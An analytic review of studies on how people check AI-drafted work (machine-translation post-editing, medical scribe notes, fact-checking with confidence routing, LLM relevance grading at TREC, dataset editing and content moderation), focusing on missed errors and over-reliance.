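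In a study by Volkart and colleagues (2022), students left about half of a neural system's errors uncorrected. According to the summary of that study in *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026), students who were not forced to read the source text first almost ignored it and edited the translation as if it were an ordinary text in their own language. Someone who edited the letter about Mrs Hall this way would fix "since three weeks" and miss the other two errors. Commercial post-editors seem to correct more errors overall but to have the same weakness. In Comparin and Mendes's 2017 study of English-to-Italian work, post-editors correctly fixed 85% of the machine's errors, but a relatively high number of the errors they left were errors of meaning.

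### Smoother drafts and missed errors

If editors rely on awkward wording to find errors, they might miss more in a more fluent draft. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, tested this by repeating an experiment with a better translation system. In 2014, he had asked 43 students to correct a Japanese translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs from Google's older statistical system. In 2017, he gave 28 similar students a translation of the same passage from Google's new neural system. Scourneau and De Faria Pires instead varied the fluency of one model's output. In September 2025, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.0 translate a British editorial into French twice, once with a prompt that only asked for a translation and once with a prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and natural French, without constructions copied from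 English. Twelve Master's students in translation each corrected one of the two versions.

| Draft | Errors in the draft | Share corrected | Errors left per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, older Google system (major errors only) | 31 | 78% | 6.9 |
| Japanese, neural Google system (major errors only) | 10 | 68% | 3.2 |
| French, plain prompt | 31 | 31% | about 21.5 |
| French, idiomatic prompt | 24 | 15% | about 20 |

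In both studies, students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the smoother draft. Yamada thinks the neural system's errors were harder to correct because they resembled the students' own. In one source sentence, Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT for help. The neural system mistranslated this, in natural Japanese, as Amelio moving to NeXT, and most of the students did not correct it.

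The fall from 78% to 68% is weak evidence that fluency made students less alert. In the conclusion, Yamada describes the difference as not significant, and different students took part in the two years. The neural system may also have removed the easy errors and left the hard ones. The same two sentences caused the most trouble in both years. Suppose the 2014 students corrected 68% of the ten hardest errors and 82% of the other 21, which gives the observed 78% overall. If the neural system then removed those 21 errors, the rate would fall to 68% in 2017 even if the students were as alert as before.

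The French experiment gives better evidence that students failed to notice errors, because its two annotators recorded attempted corrections separately. Students left 49% of the errors untouched in the plain version and 71% in the idiomatic one. When they tried to fix an error, they succeeded about 60% of the time in the plain version and 52% in the idiomatic one, so they corrected fewer errors there mostly because they noticed fewer. For example, the editorial mentioned a war that had horrified "European populations", but the idiomatic version said that it had deeply shocked public opinion, without saying whose. Three of the six students didn't restore the missing word.

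The two versions contained different errors, though, and the annotators sometimes judged those in the idiomatic version more serious. Students also varied widely. In the plain group alone, they missed between 26% and 81% of the errors, depending on the student and the annotator. With six people in each group, one or two careless students could shift the average considerably.

Editors can miss a larger share of a draft's errors and still produce a text that is as good or better. Yamada's students left fewer than half as many major errors with the neural draft, because it contained so few to begin with. The two French groups left about the same number of the original errors. When the annotators also counted mistakes that the students had introduced, the texts based on the idiomatic draft had fewer problems, at about 22 each compared with 27. On these figures, a publisher who cares about the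 finished text should prefer the smoother draft, but an organisation that employs editors to catch the machine's errors has more reason to worry about the higher rate of missed errors.

### The machine's vocabulary in the finished text

A draft can shape the final text even where the draft contains no errors. Researchers call the traces of a machine's wording in a corrected translation *post-editese*. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared post-edited translations with unaided ones in five language directions. The post-edited texts used simpler and more conventional language and followed the source language more closely.

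Farrell described a likely cause in 2018, after an experiment in which half of the students translated a text and the other half corrected a machine translation of it. Students correcting the draft tended to keep acceptable phrases, even when most of those translating from scratch preferred something else. No single choice was wrong, but together they made the phrases the machine used most often more common than they would otherwise have been.

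Later findings conflict. In a 2023 follow-up with the translation program DeepL, Farrell re-examined two phrases that had marked post-edited texts and found a smaller loss of variety. Scourneau and De Faria Pires list several studies of how post-edited texts differ from unaided translations, with mixed results, sometimes within a single study. One study they discuss, Schumacher (2025), found that students' post-edited texts had less varied vocabulary than unaided translations and followed the source's sentence structure more closely, but had sentences of about the same length.

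Their own experiment suggests that the results are mixed partly because editors change some features of a draft much more than others. The number of different words divided by the total number of words, a common measure of vocabulary, was 0.506 in the plain draft and 0.534 in the idiomatic one. After editing, the averages were 0.503 and 0.530, so the students had hardly changed it. But they did bring the sentence structures of the two versions closer together, until the measured differences were no longer statistically significant. Someone who measured only sentence structure might conclude that the draft had no effect on the edited text. With 12 texts, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in structure.

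Translators have a source text that fixes what they should say, but in other kinds of writing the draft can also supply the opinion. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3 assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found similar shifts on other topics. The assistant's suggestions changed attitudes more than merely reading similar arguments did, and warning people about the bias didn't prevent the change. An editor whose view has moved towards the draft's has less reason to change the text. Both teams measured opinions soon after the writing,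 so the shifts may not last.

### Marking the words that may be wrong

If editors overlook errors in fluent text, software could point to the suspicious words. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. The drafts came from NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model, and covered medical abstracts and social media posts. Twenty-four of the professionals edited the drafts in the main experiment, with three people per language in each of four conditions:

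- The first group saw no highlights.
- The second saw highlights from XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on errors that people had marked in other translations.
- The third saw highlights where NLLB's own word probabilities were unstable, a sign that the model was uncertain.
- The fourth saw "oracle" highlights, which marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when correcting the same text. They stood in for the best marking that software might one day achieve.

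The remaining 18 professionals made the corrections behind the oracle highlights or judged the quality of the results.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Speed depended far more on the translator than on the highlighting, and those who were fast in a warm-up task stayed fast. About two thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly with them on medical texts than they did in a later task without them, by up to a factor of two, and the same proportion worked faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. This comparison is rough because the later task used different texts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights on medical terms led translators to check terminology, while highlights on clumsy phrasing led to quick fixes.

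The highlights had opposite effects on the amount of editing in the two languages, as the share of characters that translators changed shows:

| Highlights | Into Italian | Into Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Trained error detector | 16% | 9% |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 13% | 11% |
| Oracle | 12% | 10% |

Sarti and colleagues compared edits to the same passages with and without highlights to see whether translators changed highlighted text because it had problems or because it was highlighted. Italian translators who saw the oracle highlights changed 37% of the highlighted characters, while those who worked without highlights changed only 18% of the same characters. The Dutch figures were 26% and 28%, so the highlights didn't make Dutch translators change more of the marked text, but they did make them change less of everything else. The researchers think cultural differences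 might explain the contrast between the languages. However, each language's baseline comes from just three people, so much of the contrast could be due to three Italians who edit unusually little.

Quality improved under all conditions, and ratings of individual passages differed little between conditions. The highlights showed their clearest benefit in a smaller test, which used 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted before the experiment, for instance by deleting the "no" from "no significant differences". Translators with highlights edited between 16% and 20% more of these errors than those without. Still, most translators said that the highlights hadn't influenced them or helped them find anything they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction", and others said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

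Even the oracle highlights did not consistently speed up editing and improved quality only modestly, so a more accurate detector may not help much. Highlights can also draw attention away from unmarked errors. Depending on the condition, about half to four fifths of translators' changes fell outside the highlighted text, so an editor who checked only the marked words would have missed them. Because the highlights marked words in the translation, they could not directly show that a sentence was missing.

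### Facts missing from medical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, which the doctor then checks and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and examined the 565 resulting notes before any doctor had edited them. One AI model proposed possible errors and dropped those it rated unimportant. That model and a second one, from another developer, then tried to refute each of the rest, and a third model settled disagreements. The review upheld at least one error in 31% of the notes and at least one omission in 15%.

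In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but left out the diagnosis. In another, the patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription without the allergy status. Notes with such omissions can look complete. Some types of omission, including all 53 findings of dropped diagnoses, came from a single product, so they are weak evidence about scribes in general.

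Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, far below the 54% to 86% that earlier audits had reported. Fox and colleagues attribute much of the gap to their strict rules. The reviewing models confirmed about 25% of the suspected fabrications but only 6% of the suspected omissions. A model can check for a fabrication by looking for the statement in the transcript, but to confirm an omission it has to judge whether the missing statement belonged in the note. The researchers checked 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, although a doctor who read only the medication list would still have missed it.

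Two clinicians, working separately, upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors in their samples, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be real errors. The researchers acknowledge that nearly all the flagged errors may have been real, or that clinicians may tend to accept a flag they are asked to check. The audit of the scribes therefore has the same weakness as other reviews that depend on an earlier judgment.

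A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a second model could catch omissions for the doctor. The researchers removed a known fact from otherwise complete notes and checked whether the model scored the damaged note below the intact one. Across eight model setups, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With added or altered facts, it succeeded 79% to 94% of the time. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers didn't make detection usable.

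The model did somewhat better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, as the editor of the letter about Mrs Hall would have to do. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. About a third of the facts mapped in the complete notes appeared in more than one place.

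People may not share this weakness. The same paper cites a 2025 experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. *One note in three* can't settle the question because it measured what the scribes wrote, not what a doctor would notice before signing.

### Errors in drafted replies to patients

The planted-error experiment just mentioned is apparently a 2025 simulation of doctors answering messages from patients. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, 20 primary care doctors each received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each one. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the doctors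 sent at least one reply containing an error. Doctors may have caught omissions about as often as factual errors in this study because they missed most errors of both kinds.

The patients were fictitious, and doctors may take more care when a real person will act on the answer. But 22% of the drafts contained a planted error, and if serious errors are rarer in practice, the prevalence effect suggests that doctors would miss a larger share of them. The summaries also don't mention a group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so the simulation doesn't show how many of the same mistakes doctors would have made without a draft.

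Tests that use planted errors can easily miss a kind of omission found in real messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers there compared AI drafts with what doctors had written, using 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients. The drafts were often too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. They also tended to skip follow-up questions. A doctor who starts from the patient's message may want to know whether the pain is getting worse before giving advice, but a polite, complete-looking draft doesn't remind the doctor to ask.

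Doctors don't always stay close to the draft. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study of drafts in everyday use, includes an example in which a doctor kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. In another example, a doctor turned a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain into a 59-word reply. The number of words changed doesn't show which doctor reviewed the draft more carefully. The second doctor could have shortened a wordy draft without checking its facts, and the first may have kept a paragraph because it was right.

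### The case for starting from a draft

The main argument for drafting is that it saves work without lowering quality. Sarti and colleagues cite research showing that post-editing makes translators more productive and preserves quality across several subject areas. Of Yamada's 28 students with the neural draft, 20 found post-editing easier than translating from scratch, and on average the group estimated that it took about 79% as much effort. A draft can also prevent slips, such as skipping a line in a long table of measurements, if the program reproduces every line.

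In medicine, there is better evidence that AI-drafted replies to patients are good than that they save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. Raters often found the drafts as informative and clear as clinicians' own replies, and sometimes better. In trials with real patients, however, clinicians seldom used the drafts, edited nearly all of those they did use, and didn't consistently save time, although many felt less burdened. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They found no significant difference in accuracy or relevance, and rated GPT-3.5's replies higher for empathy and readability. These ratings cover only the drafts themselves, and doctors may check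 replies least when they are usually accurate and pleasant to read.

Clinicians also leave things out when they write notes from scratch. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that they considered material, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. In the first collection, missing facts accounted for 56% of all differences, including minor ones. The standard was stricter than ordinary practice, since a good note can be brief, but the comparison gives some idea of how much doctors leave out when they work without a machine draft. *One note in three* had no doctor-written notes of the same consultations to compare with the scribes' notes, so it can't show whether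 the scribes left out more than doctors would have.

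## Experiments that filter items first and then assist the reviewer

When the same model selects items for review and drafts their answers, the selection affects how useful the drafts are. Under *confidence-based routing*, the system accepts the model's answers when its confidence is high, and people judge the rest. Reviewers therefore see drafts only for the items where the model is most often wrong, so help that works well on ordinary items may do harm in this queue.

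### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing and assistance together on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs with that verdict as the confidence score.

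The model alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people in the first round, whom the researchers had not chosen for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the people's answers for those 280 sentences and the model's for the other 1,638 gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

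The gain from routing is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on those items).

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Routing helps only if low confidence picks out items that are harder for the model than for people. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They acknowledge this limitation.

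In a later round, raters also saw the model's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. The majority of raters were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

### The errors in the high-confidence items

The paper doesn't report how many errors routing keeps from reviewers, but its figures are enough to estimate the number. The model was wrong on 12.3% of the 1,918 sentences, or about 236, and on 39.5% of the 280 uncertain ones, or about 111. The other 125 or so errors were among the 1,638 sentences that nobody reviews in the combined system.

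The confidence score therefore had a recall of 47% and a precision of 40% as a filter for the model's errors. Showing evidence to the raters cut the errors left in the queue from about 80 to about 43. It could not affect the 125 errors outside the queue, so even perfect raters would have brought the system to only 93.5%.

Sending everything to people would have made the results worse. The model was right on about 92% of the high-confidence sentences, while the people's majority vote was right on about 82%, or 87% using the higher figure for their overall accuracy in the paper's appendix. People would have corrected some of the 125 errors but overturned a larger number of correct verdicts.

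The confidence score can't reveal these errors either, because it measures only how often the model gives the same answer. If the model makes the same mistake in all 50 runs, the score is perfect. A random check of the unseen sentences would show that about 7.6% of the verdicts disagree with the reference labels. Some of those labels may also be wrong, and if 1% of them are, that could account for about 16 of the 125 apparent errors.

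### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups to find out which parts of the model's output helped. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | All 280 sentences |
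|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the model was right but caused clear over-reliance when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the model was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences. Evidence alone helped less when the model was right but did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could be due to chance.

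Which kind of help works better depends on the filter. If the model were right on 90% of the sentences in a queue and the rates in the table stayed the same, raters who saw verdicts and reasoning would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 78% for those who saw only evidence. A company that tested both displays on unfiltered items might choose the one with verdicts and then use it on a filtered queue, where showing only evidence works better. In the 90% queue, the model alone would be right more often than either group of raters.

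Other displays also failed to combine the two advantages. Adding a confidence score to a bare verdict led to over-reliance. Showing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the model was right. Raters in that group had about twice as much text to read as those in any other group, and may have ignored it.

Warnings and extra pay did not solve the problem. Raters saw warnings in several places on the display that the information could be misleading. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw verdicts and reasoning still did worse than those without help on items the model got wrong. Raters also took longer with every form of help than without it, so they weren't simply using the verdicts to finish faster.

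### Practised raters

Raters from the same pool later repeated the task, after many had gained experience with it. Without help, individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones. Showing them evidence no longer reliably changed their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it to 70.0%. The combined system reached 90.3% accuracy with unassisted raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full display.

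These results make the earlier figure of 91.3% harder to interpret. The round that produced it was open to people who had taken part in previous experiments, while the 89.3% came from the first round. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the two-point gain. It could account for about half, since practised raters reached 90.3% without help. The comparison between the ten groups is better evidence that the quotations helped less experienced raters, because those groups worked at the same time and shared no members.

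### Routing on other tasks

Later experiments found much smaller gains. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that tested knowledge, reasoning, reading and detecting deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy much more. But the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so it was a poor guide to which items people should judge.

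Low confidence also identified questions that were hard for both the model and people. On the items where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest, it was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time. By the formula above, sending all of these items to people would have lowered accuracy. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers, each with an explanation, raised their accuracy to 38.3%, but this exceeds the model's accuracy by less than one of the 122 test items. Nearly all the improvement came from items the model got right. People gained 17.4 percentage points on those items, while their gain on the others was not statistically significant.

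A larger follow-up shows how assistance can leave fewer errors for routing to exploit. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The majority vote of three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of the items, and a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so an ideal router that picked the right answer whenever either gave it would have reached 78.0%.

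Other participants saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. Their overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 61.7%. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On the rest, it was 7.3 points higher than for people without help. In a second method, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in the ones it could answer with high confidence. The effect was similar. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong, although overall accuracy rose to 64.5%.

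Giving people several candidates didn't reliably help them reject the model's first choice. On one of the datasets, which tests whether people can detect lies by AI systems, Sonnet's top candidate was sometimes wrong while another on the list was correct. Raters who picked a listed answer in those cases chose the correct one only 11% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human answer. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. They caution that their comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Still, the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's errors, so unassisted people had something to contribute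 that a second model did not.

### Four ways to judge search results

All these experiments had reference answers. People who test search engines often have only their own assessors' judgements, so they ask whether a cheaper way of judging leads to the same conclusions about which engine is best. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways of judging that organisers used side by side at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

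Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of search results for queries from Bing users, such as "why disability insurance is a smart investment". For each query, the organisers pooled the top 20 passages from every submission. Each passage then received a grade from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) in one or more of these ways:

- Assessors graded every passage from scratch.
- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, removed the passages it graded 0, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades.
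- GPT-4o removed the same kind of passage, and assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them.
- GPT-4o graded everything, with no human involvement.

The filter cut the assessors' reading by about 40%. To compare the resulting rankings of the 77 submissions, Upadhyay and colleagues used *Kendall's τ*, which is

(pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

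It is 1 when two rankings are identical. At 0.89, they disagree about which system is better in 5.5% of pairs. The table compares each kind of human grading with GPT-4o's grades on the same queries, using a score that is higher when a system places relevant passages near the top.

| How people graded | Queries | τ for the overall ranking | Average τ within one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
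| After filtering, model's grades hidden | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| After filtering, model's grades shown | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Upadhyay and colleagues used the ranking from fully manual grading as the standard and found that the two mixed methods came no closer to it than GPT-4o alone. They concluded that the human steps brought no "obvious tangible benefits".

That conclusion may understate the value of the human steps, because differences between queries could have hidden a benefit of human correction. The assessors graded different queries under each method, so the rankings from the mixed methods were compared with a ranking based on other queries. GPT-4o and manual grading, by contrast, were compared on the same 27 queries.

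The overall ranking is also a poor measure of how the assistance affected individual judgements, because averaging over many queries cancels out much of the disagreement. Within single queries, agreement with GPT-4o was higher after filtering and higher still when assessors saw its grades. Some of the first increase may come from the scoring method. If it counts unseen passages as non-relevant, as is usual, assessors can't disagree with the model about any passage it removed. The second increase may be due to anchoring or to differences between the queries. The averages for filtering and for visible grades varied by 0.08 or 0.09 in either direction when the researchers recalculated them with two thirds of the queries.

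Assessors who saw GPT-4o's grades changed many of them. They lowered 182 of about 600 passages from "perfectly relevant" to "highly relevant" and raised 75 from "related", the lowest grade that passed the filter, to "perfectly relevant". If GPT-4o underrated those 75 passages so badly, it may well have given a 0 to other relevant ones, which the assessors never saw.

One query graded from scratch asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast. The assessor gave the top grade to a passage about cancer among people of Ashkenazi Jewish (Eastern European) heritage, while GPT-4o gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o. The filter would have removed the passage before the assessor saw it, leaving no disagreement to examine.

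### Agreement that could mean anchoring or correction

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the same TREC evaluation, shows why higher agreement is hard to interpret. It examined whether the sources cited in AI-written answers supported each sentence. Human judges gave the same grade as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and in 72% when they saw its grade. Again, the two conditions covered different queries.

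Another person then regraded 537 of the disagreements from scratch. In the condition where judges could see GPT-4o's grades, this person agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the original judge 37%. The original judges had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, so seeing GPT-4o's grade may have helped them correct such mistakes. But nobody regraded a sample of the agreements, which would include any cases where judges accepted a wrong grade from GPT-4o.

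### Where the automatic ranking fails

High agreement on the overall ranking also hides disagreement about the best systems. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) recalculated τ for the 20 systems that manual grading had ranked highest. It fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which means the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Weak systems raise the overall figure because they are easy to tell apart, but researchers who want to show an advance have to beat the strong ones.

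One team had also designed its submission to exploit automatic grading by ordering its results with GPT-4o's judgements. The submission ranked fifth by GPT-4o's grades and 28th by the assessors'. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results with the organisers' grading tool. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the tool's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. The reordering also improved most systems by human standards, so the tool was useful for searching, but it could no longer be used to evaluate systems that relied on it.

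Only 27 queries were graded manually, so some of the disagreement at the top may be noise. Clarke and Dietz compared only the fully manual and fully automatic methods, so their results don't show whether assessors correcting GPT-4o's grades would have caught the submission that exploited those grades. Upadhyay and colleagues found that assessors were generally stricter than GPT-4o. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) argues that inflated grades may mask real differences between systems.

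### Few edits in a dataset written by GPT-3

In *WANLI*, GPT-3 Curie drafted whole sentence pairs, and workers seldom changed them. The published figure of 3.54% revised pairs understates how often workers made changes, because Liu and colleagues kept a revision only when both of a pair's workers had made one. If each worker had independently revised a fifth of the pairs, both would have revised about 4%. The individual rate was probably lower than a fifth, since two workers would tend to notice the same faulty drafts, but the paper doesn't report it.

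The task also discouraged editing. GPT-3's sentences were already filled in, and workers were told to make minimal changes. They earned 12 cents per pair whether or not they edited it, and the median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which works out to about 19 seconds per pair. Liu and colleagues wanted few edits because workers who rewrote freely often simplified the pairs and brought back giveaway patterns known from earlier datasets, so a low edit rate was partly intended.

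Other evidence suggests that most workers read the pairs. For about 9% of the pairs, at least one worker chose to discard the pair. Workers saw no suggested labels, yet their chance-corrected agreement on unedited pairs was 0.60, which random clicking would not produce. Many of their disagreements seem to reflect real ambiguity. When two of the researchers separately labelled 80 disputed pairs, they agreed on only 49%. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports a similar pattern in another set of sentence pairs, where agreement between annotators rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after the researchers removed the ambiguity.

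Workers who labelled carefully may still have missed some badly written sentences, since a person can label a clumsy pair correctly without revising it. Even so, a language model trained on the finished dataset did better on eight outside tests than one trained on MultiNLI, the crowdsourced dataset about four times as large that had supplied GPT-3's examples. This suggests that most drafts were good enough, but the researchers couldn't afford to test each step separately, so the filter or the human labels may account for much of the improvement.

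Some faults were also invisible to anyone reviewing one pair at a time. Of the places mentioned in *WANLI*, 46% were in the United States, compared with 26% in MultiNLI. A sentence about Chicago is not wrong on its own, so a worker would have no reason to change it, even if many others in the dataset were also set in the United States.

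## Content moderation: filtered queues, suggested verdicts and drafted replies

Software on large social media platforms scans posts for rule violations and immediately removes those it identifies with high confidence. According to *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), trained moderators judge the less certain cases, along with user-reported posts and appeals against earlier removals. Platforms usually rank the review queue, for example by how harmful a post seems or how fast it is spreading, so a post near the bottom may wait a long time. When a moderator opens a post, the screen may show which rule the software predicts it has broken.

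People still take part in most of these decisions, at least on hate speech. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, which attributes only 0.25% of more than two million removals to software alone.

### The share of violations found proactively

Platforms often publish a *proactive detection rate*, the share of the violations they acted on that their own systems found before any user reported them. Suppose software finds 1,900 violating posts and users report another 100, which makes the rate 95%. The rate would be the same whether the platform held 2,500 violating posts, of which moderation caught 80%, or 20,000, of which it caught 10%, because the rate doesn't count violations that nobody found. If some users gave up on reporting and only 50 reports came in, the rate would rise to 97.4%, although the platform would have dealt with fewer violations.

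Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show how to calculate the missing figure:

recall = violating posts acted on / (total posts × prevalence).

The prevalence has to come from a sample of everything on the platform, such as the weighted one that Pinterest draws every day.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. The literal meaning, the share of all decisions that are right, would make the figure almost useless, because a program that never removes anything is 99.8% accurate if two posts in 1,000 break a rule.

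Wei and colleagues argue that the duty should mean precision and recall, because these reflect the rights the Act has to balance. Wrongly removing a post interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and missing a violation may leave discrimination unchecked. A combined score such as F1 would hide which of the two errors a platform was making. Because companies also have a right to conduct business, they propose keeping measurement costs down by using a classifier to decide which posts to sample more heavily. Their reading is a legal argument, not a ruling, and a platform that adopted it would still have to choose which posts to count and whose judgement of a violation to treat as correct.

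### Choosing which accounts to watch

Some monitoring tracks the accounts that receive abuse instead of individual posts. Liu (2026), in *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring*, compared two ways of choosing 25 of 384 accounts to watch. The 384 accounts had received 945,987 replies, of which 19,152 were flagged as abuse. One list held the accounts with the most flagged replies. The other held those with the highest *share* of flagged replies, after the rates of small accounts were adjusted towards the average.

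The list chosen by count covered 75.56% of all flagged replies, and the list chosen by rate covered 5.04%. On the list chosen by rate, 7.13% of replies were flagged, compared with 2.27% on the list chosen by count. Only one account appeared on both lists, so a team using the list chosen by count could truthfully report that it covered three quarters of known abuse while watching almost none of the accounts with the highest rates of flagged replies.

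Much of the 75.56% comes from volume. Liu's figures imply that the 25 accounts chosen by count received about 637,000 replies, or two thirds of the total. If reading time is the limit, rather than the number of accounts, this list does hardly better than picking replies at random, which would turn up flagged ones 2.02% of the time. Attacks on people's identity made up 18.01% of the flagged replies on the list chosen by rate but only 1.94% on the list chosen by count, so a team that learned about abuse from the second list would think such attacks were rare.

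The two lists would look different even if every account were equally prone to abuse, because small accounts can have high rates by chance. Liu therefore chose accounts using a random half of the replies and checked them on the other half. Accounts chosen by rate still had about 1.85 times the flagging rate of those chosen by count. Most of this advantage disappeared in data on UK election candidates, where Liu could choose accounts using earlier replies and test them on later ones. The ratio there was between 0.90 and 1.21, depending on the date and method.

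This study counts a reply as abusive only if the dataset's text classification labelled it that way. "Coverage" therefore means coverage of abuse that the classification had already found, and neither list can be used to identify the kinds it missed.

### Highlights for professional moderators

Experiments with professional moderators are rare. Calabrese and colleagues recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, none of them new hires, and had each judge 2,400 posts in three blocks. In one block, moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw a general description of the rule the post had supposedly broken. In the third, coloured highlights marked the relevant words and labelled them, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison.

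The highlights saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. The description of the rule saved no time, probably because the moderators already knew the policy. Most said they had looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored it. Nine of the 25 moderators were clearly faster with the highlights and three were slower. All three had seen the highlights in their first block, when they were still getting used to the material.

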